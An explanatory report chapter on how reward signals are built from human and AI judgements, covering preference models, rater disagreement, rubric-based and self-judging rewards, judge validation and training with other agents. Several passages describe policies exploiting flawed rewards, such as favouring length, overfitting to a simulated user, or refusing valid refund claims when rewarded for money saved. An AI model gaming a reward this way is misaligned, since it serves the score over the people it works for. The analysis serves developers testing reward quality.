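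The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to give the raters' choices higher probability, by reducing a loss equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the supervisor preferred the refund and $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if she preferred the ticket.

A surprising answer also changes the scores more. When the refund's score is 1 higher than the ticket's, each vote for the ticket reduces the difference with a strength of 0.73, and each vote for the refund increases it with a strength of 0.27. If 73 out of 100 supervisors choose the refund, these effects balance and the difference stays at 1. If all 100 choose it, the difference keeps growing until training stops.

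Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change the predictions, so developers have to choose a zero point. Both OpenAI projects set the average score of human-written examples to zero.

The model also assumes that all outputs fit on a single scale. If A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, then A must beat C about 88% of the time. Real preferences can be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, especially when the choices are complex.

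### What comparisons leave out

A plain comparison doesn't record how strong the preference is. Suppose 95 of 100 customers slightly prefer replies that use their name, and 60 of 100 care deeply about getting a warning before the agent restricts their account. The Bradley-Terry model bases the difference in scores on how often people agree, so the difference is $\ln(95/5) \approx 2.9$ for the name and $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.4$ for the warning. The slight preference therefore counts about seven times as much. Graded comparisons would capture some of the difference in strength, but developers usually reduce them to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

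A preference label also doesn't record the reason for the choice. If a supervisor prefers a reply that is both more accurate and longer, the reward model may learn to reward length. "Learning to summarize from human feedback" reports this kind of mistake in a test of small edits that people had made to improve summaries. When an edit made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Asking raters for a comment, or for separate scores on accuracy and style, would help reveal their reasons but takes longer.

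Finally, a combined label does not record who held each preference. If the company stores only the majority's choice, it cannot later discover that customers over 60 consistently wanted something different.

### Testing the reward model on new judgements

Developers keep some judgements out of training to test the reward model. New comparisons from the same raters show whether it has learned those raters' preferences, and judgements from new raters show whether what it learned is more widely shared. InstructGPT's developers divided their raters into five groups, trained on four groups' judgements and tested on the fifth's. Accuracy was 72.4% for the raters whose judgements were used in training and 69.6% for the new raters. The small drop is encouraging, but all the raters worked on the same project, so the result doesn't show how well the model would predict the preferences of people in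 general.

An accuracy of 70% is close to human level, because people agree with each other only slightly more often. The larger summarisation model was trained only on Reddit posts, yet on news summaries it matched raters' choices 66.5% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

Targeted tests can reveal weaknesses that average accuracy hides. When the summarisation researchers swapped people's roles in some summaries, the larger reward model correctly preferred the original 97.2% of the time. But the same model did not reward many of the edits that shortened summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Removing low-confidence labels or the less reliable raters generally didn't help.

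### How preferences vary between people

The PRISM dataset shows how much the results can depend on who gives the feedback. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants described themselves and their values, then chose a topic, rated replies from up to four models and continued talking to the one they rated highest. Some conversations were about anything the participant liked, and others about personal values or a controversial subject.

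The models' ranking depended on who judged them and on the topic. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not in open conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse. People also differed in their judgements when they asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

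Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small panel choosing one model for everybody. Panels of 10 people were more likely than panels of 100 to pick a model that the wider population rated poorly. In the US data, panels of 100 white participants made choices that were better on average for the whole population than those of representative panels of 100, but worse for non-white participants.

No model was the first choice of a majority. Even the most popular one in the US had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared beside three random others. This is well above the 25% expected by chance, and people who chose another model may still have found the most popular one acceptable.

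The participants were all English-speaking online workers, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. Results from 100 people were also noisy, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than any one model's change in rank.

### One reward for people who disagree

Suppose 60 supervisors want the agent to refund a disputed charge immediately, and 40 want it to ask for proof first. If the company keeps only the majority label, the reward model learns as if all 100 had agreed. If it keeps every label, the reward model scores the refund only 0.4 higher. But a policy trained to earn the highest reward will still tend to choose the refund every time, unless the penalty for moving away from the reference policy prevents this.

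Averaging ratings can produce a different result. In this example, half the customers like short replies and half like detailed ones:

| Reply | Customers who like brevity | Customers who like detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Medium | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Long | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The medium-length reply wins, although it is nobody's first choice. That compromise may be acceptable for length, but refunding half the money would be a less sensible way to settle the argument about disputed charges.

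Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models score two responses too far apart when raters disagree about which is better. One model, trained on combined ratings from HelpSteer2, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed, and still 1.34 points apart when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Training on every individual label instead didn't solve the problem.

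No method of combining preferences is completely neutral. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* connects this problem to impossibility results in social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. Under Arrow's theorem, the best known of these results, no voting rule can turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting a few basic fairness conditions. One way around these results is to assume we can compare how strongly different people feel, but ordinary preference comparisons don't collect that information.

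### Ways to handle disagreement

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores. A reply that everyone scores 3 out of 5 has the same average as one that half score 1 and half score 5, but the spread is different. Zhang and colleagues built reward models that learn this spread from individual judgements. Given one divided pair and one agreed pair, the chance of correctly telling which was which was 16 percentage points higher than with standard reward models. Several people have to judge each pair, so a fixed budget covers fewer pairs. The company still has to decide what the agent should do when opinions are divided. The agent might ask the customer how much detail she wants.

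The company could also fit a separate reward for each group. The agent could then send short replies to customers who like brevity and long ones to those who like detail, and both groups would rate their replies a 9. This only works if the agent knows which group a customer belongs to, which may require sensitive information, and people within a group can still disagree. If every customer must get the same reply, the company could choose the one that is best for the least satisfied group. That protects minorities, but a very small group could then determine what everyone gets.

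Separate rewards also leave less data for each reward model. If the company divides 40,000 comparisons equally among five groups, each model learns from 8,000. Based on the trend in the summarisation project, this would lower accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, so separate rewards are worthwhile only if the groups' preferences differ enough to make up for the loss.

Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add context to misleading posts, favours notes approved by people who usually disagree. Enrolled users vote on whether a proposed note is helpful. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the algorithm works out users' viewpoints from their votes alone, using matrix factorisation, a technique common in recommendation systems. In simplified form, it predicts user $u$'s vote on note $n$ as

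$$\hat{v}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $i_u$ is how generously the user tends to rate, $f_u$ is the user's viewpoint and $f_n$ is how strongly the note appeals to one side. The algorithm decides which notes to show using $i_n$, the note's approval that viewpoint doesn't explain.

Suppose 80 voters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. Ignoring $\mu$ and $i_u$, the bridging score $i_n$ is halfway between the two groups' approval rates:

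| Note | Approval among the 80 | Approval among the 20 | Overall approval | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 35% | 83% | 0.65 |
| B | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.73 |

A simple vote would choose note A, but the bridging rule chooses B.

Meta has adopted a similar system. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of how such notes depend on professional fact-checkers, cites early evidence that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects. But voting takes time, and the rule cannot correct for missing input, such as when nobody writes a note about a misleading post. It may also reject an accurate note because one side dislikes it.

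*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes using the bridging score as a reward for language models that write notes, and calls the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. It also proposes rewarding notes that try new styles or framings, so that the model doesn't just copy what has already won approval. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't show that the method would train a better model.

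## Collecting judgements from an AI model

Developers collect comparisons from an AI judge much as they do from people. Someone writes criteria, the judge compares two replies, and a reward model is trained on the answers. The biggest difference is that the developer can record the probability a language model assigns to each possible answer, rather than just the choice a person would give.

### From a rubric to a label

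The first step is to write the rubric. Part of the company's might be:

- Prefer the reply that does more to solve the customer's problem.
- Do not prefer a reply because it is longer.
- A reply that restricts an account when the customer has made no threat loses to any reply that doesn't.

The rubric then goes into a prompt. Lee and colleagues built theirs from instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text with its two candidates, and a closing phrase such as "Preferred Summary=" for the model to complete. They tried both short instructions, which were little more than a question about which candidate was better, and detailed ones like those that human raters receive. They also tried asking for reasoning first. In one call, the model explained which candidate was better. They then added this explanation to the prompt and asked for the answer in a second call.

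The table shows how often the labels from PaLM 2 L matched human choices.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short instructions, reasoning first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Short instructions, two worked examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instructions, reasoning first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

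With short instructions, asking the model to reason before judging helped on all three tasks. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness, and adding eight of them to the detailed instructions cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%. Many of the other differences are about one point, on three to four thousand pairs per task, so a developer would do better to test several prompts on its own data than to copy the best-scoring one. The model's reasoning can also be wrong. In one example, the model faulted a summary for claiming that a woman had graduated from college, although the summary mentioned her "lack of college graduation".

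Next, the developer reads a probability off the answer. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "2" a probability of 0.2, with the remainder spread over other words. Rescaling the two so that they add up to 1 gives the first reply

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.2} = 0.75$$

That number depends partly on which reply came first. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest model, PaLM 2 XS, did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always choosing the second. So they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. If a reply gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, its label is 0.55, which is close to a tie. That seems right, because the judge was mostly responding to position.

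A reward model can learn from these fractional labels directly. In the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.7 works like 70 votes out of 100, so training moves the score difference toward $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Rounding the label up to 1 would have the same effect as a unanimous vote.

In its work on Constitutional AI, Anthropic found that fractional labels worked much better than rounded ones. But when the model is asked to reason first, its explanation usually ends by naming the better response, so the probability that follows is close to 0 or 1 even when the case is doubtful. Models trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. Anthropic's crude solution was to limit every probability to between 40% and 60%, so even a confident explanation produces a target score difference of at most $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$.

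### Scoring outputs directly

The developer can also skip the reward model and have the judge rate each new reply during training. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the judge rates an output from 1 to 10, but the reward isn't simply the rating it would write. They read off the probability of every rating, averaged the ratings with those probabilities as weights, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1:

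$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

Suppose the judge gives a reply a probability of 0.2 for a 5, 0.5 for a 7 and 0.3 for an 8. The average is

$$0.2 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 7 + 0.3 \times 8 = 6.9$$

On a linear scale from −1 to 1, that becomes

$$2 \times \frac{6.9 - 1}{10 - 1} - 1 \approx 0.31$$

Keeping only the most likely rating would give this reply a 7, the same as many slightly better and slightly worse ones. The average preserves those small differences, which is useful for choosing between several decent replies to the same message during training.

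Direct scoring's main advantage is that it uses no reward model that could go out of date as the policy's outputs change. Lee and colleagues tested direct scoring on summaries, comparing it with a reward model trained on the same judge's comparisons. The judge was PaLM 2 XS. Human evaluators preferred the directly scored policy to the baseline 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained with the reward model. Head-to-head, they preferred the directly scored policy 60% of the time, or 56% after an adjustment for length. PaLM 2 XS had matched human choices between summaries only 62.7% of the time, so even a fairly weak judge can provide a useful reward when the starting policy has a lot of room to improve.

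Direct scoring requires a judge call for every sample. If the company trains on 30,000 messages and samples 16 replies to each, it needs 480,000 calls. Labelling 5,000 pairs in both orders to train a reward model takes 10,000 calls, and the reward model then scores the replies using less computation. Lee and colleagues used their smallest model as the judge because direct scoring needs so many calls.

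### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's 2022 method uses AI judgements first to rewrite bad answers and then to compare better ones. It aimed to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm.

1. The process starts with an assistant that human feedback has trained to be helpful but not harmless. It answers 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful responses.
2. The assistant criticises its own answer according to a written principle, then rewrites the answer to fix the problem. It does this four times for each prompt, with a principle drawn at random from a set of 16 each time.
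3. A fresh language model learns to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. This new model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model then says which is better under a principle drawn from another set of 16.
5. A preference model trains on these 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.
6. Reinforcement learning trains the model from step 3, using the preference model's score as the reward.

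In Anthropic's example of the second step, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The critique is that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. In the rewritten answer, the assistant advises against the hacking.

The rewriting gives reinforcement learning a better starting point, since the model already produces many acceptable answers for the judge to reward. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models produced answers that scored about as well when they rewrote without a critique, though small models benefited from one. Anthropic kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. Using more principles didn't raise harmlessness scores, although Anthropic thought it made the answers more varied.

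People still made many of the judgements. Researchers chose the principles in what Anthropic calls an ad hoc way, and wrote the examples that showed the models how to apply them. Hired workers wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, supplied every helpfulness comparison, and judged the finished models.

Those workers found the resulting models significantly less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm. The models also almost never gave evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". But the comparison wasn't entirely fair to human feedback. Anthropic had collected the human harm labels under older instructions that covered only harm, which tended to reward evasion, and it now told evaluators to prefer answers that explained the objection. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions. This also shows a practical advantage of the method, because a developer that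 changes its mind about evasion can edit a principle and have the model relabel everything, while human raters would have to redo their labels.

### Rubrics written for each task

A constitution has to apply to any prompt, so its principles are general. Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 instead uses criteria written for individual prompts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient, one essential criterion was a clear recommendation of about 150 mEq over the first four hours, which a judge can check without knowing much medicine.

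The usual reward, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) sets out, is a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues divided it by the total weight, so that long and short rubrics are comparable:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the output meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. They set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With those weights, the company's rubric for the double charge might be:

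| Criterion | Kind | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right refund amount | Essential | 1.0 |
| States when the money will arrive | Important | 0.7 |
| Apologises | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids restricting the account | Pitfall | 0.9 |

A reply that gets only the amount wrong scores $1.9/2.9 \approx 0.66$. A reply that gives the right amount but leaves out the date and the apology gets the same score, although most customers would think it much better. A reply that restricts the customer's account but does everything else well scores $2.0/2.9 \approx 0.69$, higher than either.

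One remedy is a veto. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit from the other criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a model that psychologists use to score exams. In its standard form, the chance that an output of quality $\theta$ meets criterion $j$ is

$$P(c_j = 1 \mid \theta) = \sigma\left(a_j(\theta - b_j)\right)$$

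where $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply it separates good outputs from bad ones. The reward then depends on what the whole pattern of passes and failures implies about quality. If nearly every reply apologises, good or bad, the apology has a low $a_j$ and hardly counts. Using a small policy, Qwen3.5-4B, they report an average score 1.7 points higher than with GRPO, a standard training algorithm, across four test sets.

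Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the full rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10, which did best overall in their tests. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations for which physicians wrote the criteria, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the judge received | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
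| A rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model that had the reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric clearly helped a judge with no other guidance. But showing the judge a good answer gave most of the same benefit, and the best rubrics depended on a good answer too. A developer with no experts and no reference answers should expect a smaller benefit. Importance weights didn't improve the results in a separate test, where rubrics scored 38.8% without importance labels and 37.2% with them. GPT-4o-mini both provided the reward in training and graded the trained models, so part of the gain could be specific to this judge.

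A rubric can also go out of date. Once every reply gives the right refund amount, that criterion adds the same number to every score and no longer helps distinguish better replies from worse ones. The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) rewrites the criteria based on the policy's latest answers and discards criteria that don't separate those answers. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric-writing model alongside the policy. Human preferences can also guide the rubric writer. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a rubric writer trained by reinforcement learning gave better results for research agents than general rubrics written by people or specific ones written by GPT-5.

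Checking criteria one by one requires a separate verdict for each criterion on each reply. With 7.5 criteria per prompt, the average in Gunjal and colleagues' data, judging sixteen replies to one prompt takes 120 verdicts. This is less of an obstacle than it used to be. In *Autorubric* (2026), a 50-step training run on prompts with about seven criteria each produced about 12,800 replies, and judging them cost roughly $12, or around a tenth of a cent per reply.

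### Judges that reason, use tools and grade themselves

Newer judges often have to justify each verdict. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge writes a sentence or two of reasoning about each criterion before giving no credit, half credit or full credit. If a program can check the criterion, the judge only finds the relevant value in the response and passes it to a scoring tool. For example, the company's judge could extract "$40" from a reply, and the payment script would then check whether that amount is correct.

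A reward can also combine a judge's scores with other checks. For agents that write research reports, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases 50% of the reward on a rubric, 20% on format, 20% on citation quality, and 10% on the use of search.

The judge can also be the model in training, as in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its own models. Rules and test cases still provide the reward where outputs are easy to check. For everything else, DeepSeek has stopped using reward models that only output a number. Instead, the policy itself evaluates outputs in writing, with the help of rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek claims that this gives highly robust scores and needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations. Although DeepSeek is assessing its own product, the report does show that a major laboratory has replaced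 the standard reward model without giving up human labels altogether.

Having a model judge its own answers makes sense if recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. What the model learns about a subject can also improve its judgements, and the judge doesn't fall behind the policy. But the model's standard can shift during training, so a score of 8 at the end may not mean what it meant at the start. The model may also favour its own writing style, a problem covered later in the report.

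### Checking a judge before training on it

A developer should test the judge on human labels that nobody used to write the rubric or choose the prompt, and break the results down by category. Suppose the company's supervisors label 1,000 pairs of replies and the judge agrees with them 90% of the time:

| Subject of the message | Pairs | Judge agrees | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 600 | 582 | 97% |
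| Technical faults | 300 | 288 | 96% |
| Abuse | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The average agreement rate hides a serious fault. A judge that guessed would agree about half the time, so a rate of 30% suggests that this one is applying a criterion backwards, perhaps by preferring replies that restrict anyone who swears. Collecting more labels from the same judge cannot correct a consistent mistake like this, and the average rises as the easy categories become more common.

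Small categories need extra labels. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on the 30% is about nine points either way, which is small enough to show that something is wrong. With ten pairs, the company could easily mistake the fault for chance. It can oversample pairs about abuse for labelling, then weight each category by its frequency in the traffic when it calculates the overall rate.

It would be unrealistic to expect an AI judge to agree with human raters 100% of the time, because people also disagree with each other. Lee and colleagues point out that their judge's 78% agreement on summaries compares well with the 73–77% between people. The comparison may overstate how well the judge does, though, because they tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been confident.

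Consistency is easier to measure because it needs no human labels. The company can run each pair in both orders and count how often the judge picks the same position both times. If that happens in more than half of the pairs, as it did with PaLM 2 XS, averaging the two results will produce many near-ties, which give the reward model little training signal. A low rate is necessary but does not show that the judge is accurate, since a judge that always picks the longer reply is perfectly consistent.

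Items with known answers can test whether a judge detects particular faults. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that medical practitioners had approved, made a deliberately worse version of each, and checked which one the judge rated higher. Giving the judge a rubric improved accuracy at every model size they tried, and helped small judges most. The company could do the same by changing the refund amount in a good reply, or by adding two paragraphs of padding. It could also take a rude but harmless message and have the judge compare a normal reply with one that restricts the account.

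The same approach works on rubrics. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tests whether a judge can recognize that a good rubric is better than a copy in which a model has inserted one plausible but harmful criterion. For the company, that criterion might be "closes the conversation quickly".

Known-answer tests can become too easy. Anthropic had 221 comparisons for testing whether a model could pick the more helpful, honest and harmless response. When models got well over 90% of them right, its researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. If the judge keeps learning during training, the company would also need to keep repeating the tests.

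The company should do a small trial run even with a judge that passes before committing to it. Lee and colleagues trained two summarization policies with labels from different prompts. The labels that agreed with people 78.0% of the time produced a better policy than those that agreed 76.1% of the time, and evaluators preferred its summaries 59% of the time. But the better policy's reward model was less accurate, at 74.2% compared with 77.9% for the other. Two policies are too few to establish whether label agreement or reward model accuracy is the more reliable measure in general.

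If the company can't get people to judge the results of the trial, a second AI judge can help, provided that both judges grade the same replies. *Autorubric* checked its trained model with a different judge but also generated new replies for that check. The result was in the expected direction, but the paper treats it as inconclusive because both the judge and the replies had changed.

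## Learning from other agents with aims of their own

The customer's AI assistant takes part in the task, unlike an AI judge. It responds to the company's agent in whatever way recovers the most money for the customer, so the agent's reward depends on the assistant's choices.

Let $q_t(z \mid x, y)$ be the probability, at time $t$ in training, that the assistant gives response $z$ when the company's agent answers message $x$ with $y$. If $R$ is the score for the outcome, the average reward for that answer is

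$$r_t(x, y) = \sum_z q_t(z \mid x, y)\, R(x, y, z)$$

Suppose an agent scores 1 if a dispute is settled and 0 if it isn't, and it offers to return half the disputed sum. If the other party's assistant accepts 80% of the time, the offer scores 0.8 on average. The assistant's developers then keep training it, and it learns that a refusal often brings a better offer. If it now accepts only 30% of the time, the same offer scores 0.3 on average.

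This makes old data less useful, because conversations from before the change show what used to work. It also makes scores harder to interpret, because a rising average may mean that the company's agent has improved or that its counterparts have become easier to satisfy. The company can separate the two by regularly testing its agent against a fixed set of older assistants.

### Advice from a trained agent

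Another agent can help a learner by telling it whether its actions are right. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, a rule for using such feedback from people who aren't experts. Advise changes the learner's action probabilities directly instead of changing its reward.

Suppose each "right" or "wrong" from the trainer is correct with probability $C$, and $D$ is the number of "right" signals minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong before any feedback, the probability that it is right is now

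$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^D}{C^D + (1-C)^D}$$

With $C = 0.8$ and $D = 3$, this gives

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} = \frac{0.512}{0.520} \approx 0.98$$

Each "right" multiplies the odds by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and each "wrong" divides them by 4, so ten "right" signals and seven "wrong" ones have the same effect as three "right" signals. A trainer with $C = 0.5$ is guessing, so its feedback doesn't change the odds. If $C$ is 0.2, the trainer is usually wrong, and three "right" signals lower the probability to about 2%.

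The learner multiplies these probabilities by those of its own policy and rescales the results so they add up to 1. For the message about the double charge, the policy gives "refund" 0.5, "technical fault" 0.4 and "abuse" 0.1. If $D$ is 3 for "refund", 0 for "technical fault" and −1 for "abuse", the new probabilities are about 0.69, 0.28 and 0.03.

Since the formula contains only $C$ and $D$, it works the same way for human and artificial trainers. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition Using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) used it with two artificial trainers. The learner was a wristband that recognised 20 activities, such as walking and sitting. Every five seconds it chose between a simpler analysis of its motion data and a fuller one that used more battery. One trainer used infrared motion sensors around the house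 and the other used depth cameras. Each compared its guess at the activity with the wristband's and used the result to judge the choice of analysis. With this feedback, the wristband learned faster and reached a higher reward than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Choosing between the analyses at random gave slightly fewer errors but used more than twice as much power.

The original rule requires the developer to know $C$ in advance. Yamagata and colleagues instead estimated it during training by checking the trainer against the learner's own experience. If $P$ is the learner's current belief that an action is right, and the trainer has given $h^+$ "right" signals and $h^-$ "wrong" ones, each step of the estimate is

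$$C = \frac{P h^+ + (1-P) h^-}{h^+ + h^-}$$

With eight "right" signals, two "wrong" ones and $P = 0.9$, this gives 0.74. The method repeats the step until the result stops changing, then averages over situations to get one reliability for each trainer. The cameras were only slightly more reliable than the infrared sensors, which the researchers would not have guessed beforehand. But a learner with mistaken beliefs could underrate a trainer that corrects those beliefs.

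*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extended the rule to groups of trainers that might include deliberately misleading ones. The learner requested feedback only on the actions it was least certain about, and a pre-trained program gave the feedback in place of human trainers. Preliminary results showed faster learning in most of the tasks, which included simple games and simulated control of blood glucose.

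Advise assumes that errors are independent, and an adviser with its own aims is likely to break this assumption. Suppose the customer's assistant calls every refund "right", and refunds really are due in 80% of disputes, so its reliability is 80%. If the company's agent asks it three times about one dispute, Advise gives a 98% probability that the refund is due. The true figure is still 80%, because the assistant would call the refund "right" whether or not it was due. Several advisers built on the same model can cause a similar problem if they share its mistakes. Estimating one average reliability for each adviser wouldn't reveal either problem. Bignold and colleagues therefore recommend that the learner, or the system that stores the advice, check the advice instead of leaving this to the adviser.

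### Self-play and opponents

An opponent gains when the learner loses. In self-play, the learner plays against a current or earlier copy of itself, and the rules of the game determine the reward. The opponent improves along with the learner, so the game never becomes too easy. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way in 2017, without studying human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

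That test used a fixed opponent because a learner's win rate in self-play doesn't measure its progress. However strong it becomes, it wins about half its games against an exact copy of itself.

Self-play can also cycle through strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the opponent plays one move 60% of the time and each of the others 20%.

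| Learner's move | Average reward if the opponent favours rock | Average reward if the opponent favours paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.4 |
| Paper | 0.4 | 0 |
| Scissors | −0.4 | 0.4 |

If a learner plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself that favours rock, it should switch to paper. Once the copy also switches to paper, the reward for playing paper falls to zero and the best move becomes scissors, then rock again. Neither player gets better at the game. Training against a mixture of earlier versions helps, because a move then has to work against older strategies as well as the latest one.

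The company could have its agent play both sides of refund disputes, but a dispute, unlike a game of Go, has no clear win to reward. If the reward were the money saved, the agent would learn to resist every claim, including valid ones, and its copy would become an increasingly stubborn customer. The company would need a separate check on what each customer was owed and would have to confirm that the copy argues like a real customer.

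### Partners with partly shared goals

Partners in a shared task share a reward, so each one's best action depends on what the other does. Suppose the company has one agent for messages and another for payments, and both get a reward of 1 when a refund goes through correctly. The message agent may start writing "return" when a refund is urgent, and the payments agent may learn to treat that word as a sign of urgency. The pair does well, but a new payments agent trained elsewhere would misread the word. The next section explains how categories can form between agents in this way. The shared reward also doesn't show which agent deserved the credit.

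Many partners share only part of an agent's goal. Sotopia tests social skills by putting two agents in a scenario, giving each a private goal and having them talk for up to 20 turns. An AI judge scores the conversation on seven aspects, including whether the agents reached their goals, whether they kept secrets and how their relationship fared. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on Sotopia and nine other tasks, then tested it on 100 hard Sotopia scenarios.

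| Model | Sotopia score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.277 |
| GPT-5.4, for comparison | 0.300 |
| After training on scores alone | 0.423 |
| After training on scores and written critiques | 0.470 |

In the last version, the judge also wrote a critique, the model tried again with the critique in its prompt, and training used both attempts. The model got no critiques during the test. Training on scores alone made the model worse at keeping secrets, even as its overall score rose, and the critiques helped prevent this. An agent that negotiates better but reveals the largest refund it can offer would serve the company poorly. The scores come from an AI judge, so they don't show that people would find the model a better partner.

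### Training with simulated users

Developers now often train conversational agents with a language model in the role of the user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used a typical set-up:

1. A language model summarises what the user wanted in a real conversation, such as a shorter version of a text.
2. The simulated user receives this goal and talks to the assistant for up to five rounds. The assistant sees only the messages.
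3. Two AI judges, which can see the goal, score the whole conversation from 0 to 10.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the assistant using the average score.

The simulated user determines which situations the assistant encounters, though it doesn't give the score here. A simulator that always states its request clearly gives the assistant little practice with people who don't. Some simulators also judge the assistant's replies. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes training an assistant with simulators that assess each reply in the first person, as a user would.

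Suh and colleagues trained several copies of a small assistant and changed only the simulated user. Three simulators were ordinary language models instructed to play a user, and the fourth was a model fine-tuned on messages real users sent to chatbots. The first column of results shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real conversations. The other columns show the judges' scores, rescaled to 100, when the assistant talked to two of the simulators.

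| Simulated user in training | Wins on WildBench | Score with the plain role-player | Score with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Plain role-player | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-player with personas | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

All the trained assistants look about equally good when tested with the plain role-player, but the best and worst are almost ten points apart when tested with the fine-tuned simulator. The assistant that trained with the plain role-player had apparently learned how to handle that simulator, and much of what it learned didn't carry over to the fine-tuned one. A developer who tests an agent only with its training partner would miss this problem.

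The researchers also had 283 people do writing tasks with two assistants side by side, for at least five rounds. People preferred the assistant trained with the plain role-player to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1% of the time. Using a larger model as the role-player brought no significant gain on WildBench, while enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 67.9% to 75.0%. The larger role-player may write more fluently without behaving more like a real user.

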